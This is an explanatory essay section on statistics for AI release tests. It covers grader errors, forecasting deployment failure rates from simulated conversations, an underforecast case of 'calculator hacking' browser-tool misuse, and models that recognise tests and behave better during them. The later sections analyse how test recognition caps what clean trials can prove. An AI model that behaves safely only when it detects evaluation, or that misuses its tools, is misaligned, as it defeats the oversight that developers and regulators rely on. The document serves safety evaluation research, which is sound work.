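Averaging protects the developer only if the prior includes the ways a grader could fail. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a software error stops the grader from flagging anything. Under a uniform prior for the failure rate, 3,000 clean trials raise that 1 percent to 97 percent, because a clean run is far more likely with a broken grader than with a working grader and a failure rate drawn from that prior. A more realistic prior would give a smaller increase. Planting some known failures among the test outputs would show, with little effort, whether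 the grader has this error. Measuring s requires more, because the planted failures must be about as hard to recognise as the ones the new model would produce.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine Bayesian and frequentist methods. They write a single likelihood for the human-labelled outputs and the outputs that only the grader has scored, and find the values of θ, s and f that make all the data most probable. They restrict s and f to 75 percent Bayesian intervals calculated from the human labels. If the grader caught 80 of 100 human-labelled failures, for example, s would have to lie between about 75 and 84 percent. The restriction stops a small set of labels from pulling the estimates to implausible values.

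The constrained estimates had a mean squared error up to about 9 percent lower than those of comparable methods. A version that groups outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group did up to about 30 percent better than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few human labels. The method introduces some bias to reduce variance, and a 75 percent interval will often exclude the true value. It gives a better estimate of the failure rate, but a release test must also limit how often an unsafe model would pass.

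### Forecasting real use

Even if every trial is graded correctly, the test prompts may differ from those the model receives in deployment. Williams and colleagues tried to solve this problem by simulating deployment. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then scored each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of replies showing each kind to forecast its rate after release, and later checked the forecasts by applying the same grader to conversations after release.

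Across three releases and 20 categories, the 60 forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and were generally within a factor of two to five of them. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused failures before, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the older tests were right 54 percent of the time.

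On the preregistered score, the GPT-5.4 forecasts did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had also updated these forecasts after the model's release, although before anyone on the team looked at the results. And because the same grader was used for both the forecast and the check, any kind of failure it always misses would be absent from both.

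The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, the misuse of the browser tool described earlier. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 10 per 100,000. The conversations for the simulation came from a pool of about 200,000 with GPT-5.2. If each supplied one reply, the forecast corresponds to about three failures in 200,000 trials, where a model at the limit would average 20. The verdicts would have been:

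| Method | Result for a limit of 10 per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Exact test | p-value of about 3 in a million |
| 95% upper bound | 3.9 per 100,000 |
| Bayes factor, uniform prior | about 3 billion |
| Bayes factor, all unsafe probability at the limit | about 18,200 |

Both methods would have wrongly passed the model with great confidence, even with the most cautious choice of unsafe rate. The calculations were correct for the simulation, but the simulation differed from real use. GPT-5.2's real rate of 11.0 per 100,000 was much cruder evidence, but it was already over the limit and would have been a warning.

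Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to the simulated environment rather than to changes in what users asked. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that served users, and they say they have since corrected it. They estimate that their largest error would still have been about a factor of 2.5 if the environment had been perfectly faithful.

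Tools remain hard to simulate because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as files and websites. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had no extra information, a model asked to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what chance would produce, when the imitating model could also use the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access.

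Outside auditors rarely have access to users' private conversations with a developer's models. The average forecast based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. Even OpenAI's sample excluded business customers, developers using the API and conversations with attached files.

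### Allowing for forecast errors

A frequentist can allow for these errors by testing against a stricter limit. If real failure rates could be up to five times the simulated ones, the simulated rate must be below 2 per 100,000. Three failures in 200,000 trials then give a p-value of 43 percent, so the model does not pass. With a margin of two instead of five, the p-value would be 1 percent and the model would still pass.

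A Bayesian can treat the ratio of the real failure rate to the simulated one as an unknown. Suppose the developer is 95 percent sure that the ratio is between one-fifth and five, and uses a normal distribution for its logarithm. With a uniform prior for the simulated rate, the probability that the real rate is over the limit rises from 3 in a million, which assumes the two rates are equal, to about 3.5 percent. The model would still pass if the developer required a 95 percent probability that the real rate is below the limit.

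The developer can check that prior against past forecasts. Under it, the chance of even one 21-fold error in 60 forecasts would be only about 1 percent. If the developer is only 80 percent sure that the ratio is within a factor of five, about one such error should occur, and the probability of being over the limit is about 10 percent. The model would then fail. (Both calculations treat the forecasts as independent, although several could be wrong for the same reason.)

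### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use. They labelled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. In alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76 percent of transcripts, compared with 0.12 percent in real use. In simulated deployments, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations.

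A model that can recognise tests doesn't necessarily behave differently in them, but if it does, the effect on the calculation is the same as that of a grader that misses failures. Suppose a model never fails in trials that it takes for tests, and fails at its usual rate in the others. If it takes 14 percent of trials for tests, which is 2.6 times the rate at which it takes real conversations for tests, the developer needs 3,482 clean trials instead of 2,995. If it recognises 98.9 percent of trials, the developer needs about 272,000, and if it recognises all of them, no number is enough. The figure of 3,482 may be too low, because the prompts most likely to cause harm may also be the easiest to recognise as tests.

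The effect on a Bayes factor is even larger. Suppose an unsafe model has probability r of recognising the whole test and behaving safely throughout. Its probability of a clean run is then at least r, so the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1/r, however many trials the developer runs. In the running example with a uniform prior, an r of 5 percent reduces the factor from 19,117 to 6.3.

Kaur makes a more general version of this argument. If a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, every later result depends on that strategy. More tests, even of different kinds, then can't provide more information about the model's safety than knowing the strategy would. The most useful remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. A frequentist has no error guarantee for real use without a limit on how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, and a Bayesian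 needs a prior for the size of that change.

### Margins or priors

The two ways of handling doubt differ most when several doubts apply at once. Suppose the limit is again 1 in 1,000, the grader is known to catch 80 percent of failures without false alarms, and the trials come from a simulated deployment whose failure rates may differ from the real ones. The table gives the number of clean trials needed to pass a frequentist test at the 5 percent level or to reach a 95 percent Bayesian probability of safety, using the priors from the calculator-hacking example.

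| Treatment of the gap between simulation and real use | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 3,744 |
| Bayesian, 95% sure that it is within a factor of 5 | about 6,500 |
| Bayesian, 80% sure that it is within a factor of 5 | about 11,000 |
| Frequentist margin of 5 | 18,722 |
| Frequentist margin of 21 | about 78,600 |

Worst-case margins multiply, so a developer who adds one for every doubt may need more test conversations than it can afford to run. The Bayesian analysis needs fewer because it gives little weight to the possibility that all the worst cases occur together. This is reasonable if the problems have separate causes but too lenient if they share one, as when a new kind of behaviour is both hard for the grader to recognise and rare in old conversations.

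The frequentist limit on false releases holds only if the true gap is within the margin, and the Bayesian probability is only as reliable as the prior for the gap. The clean run can't confirm the margin or the prior, but outside data can improve them. Labelled outputs can be used to measure the grader's errors, and past releases can be used to compare simulated rates with real ones. OpenAI's 60 comparisons give a developer some basis for a margin or a prior for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, but a new kind of agent with new tools may have no earlier releases to compare.
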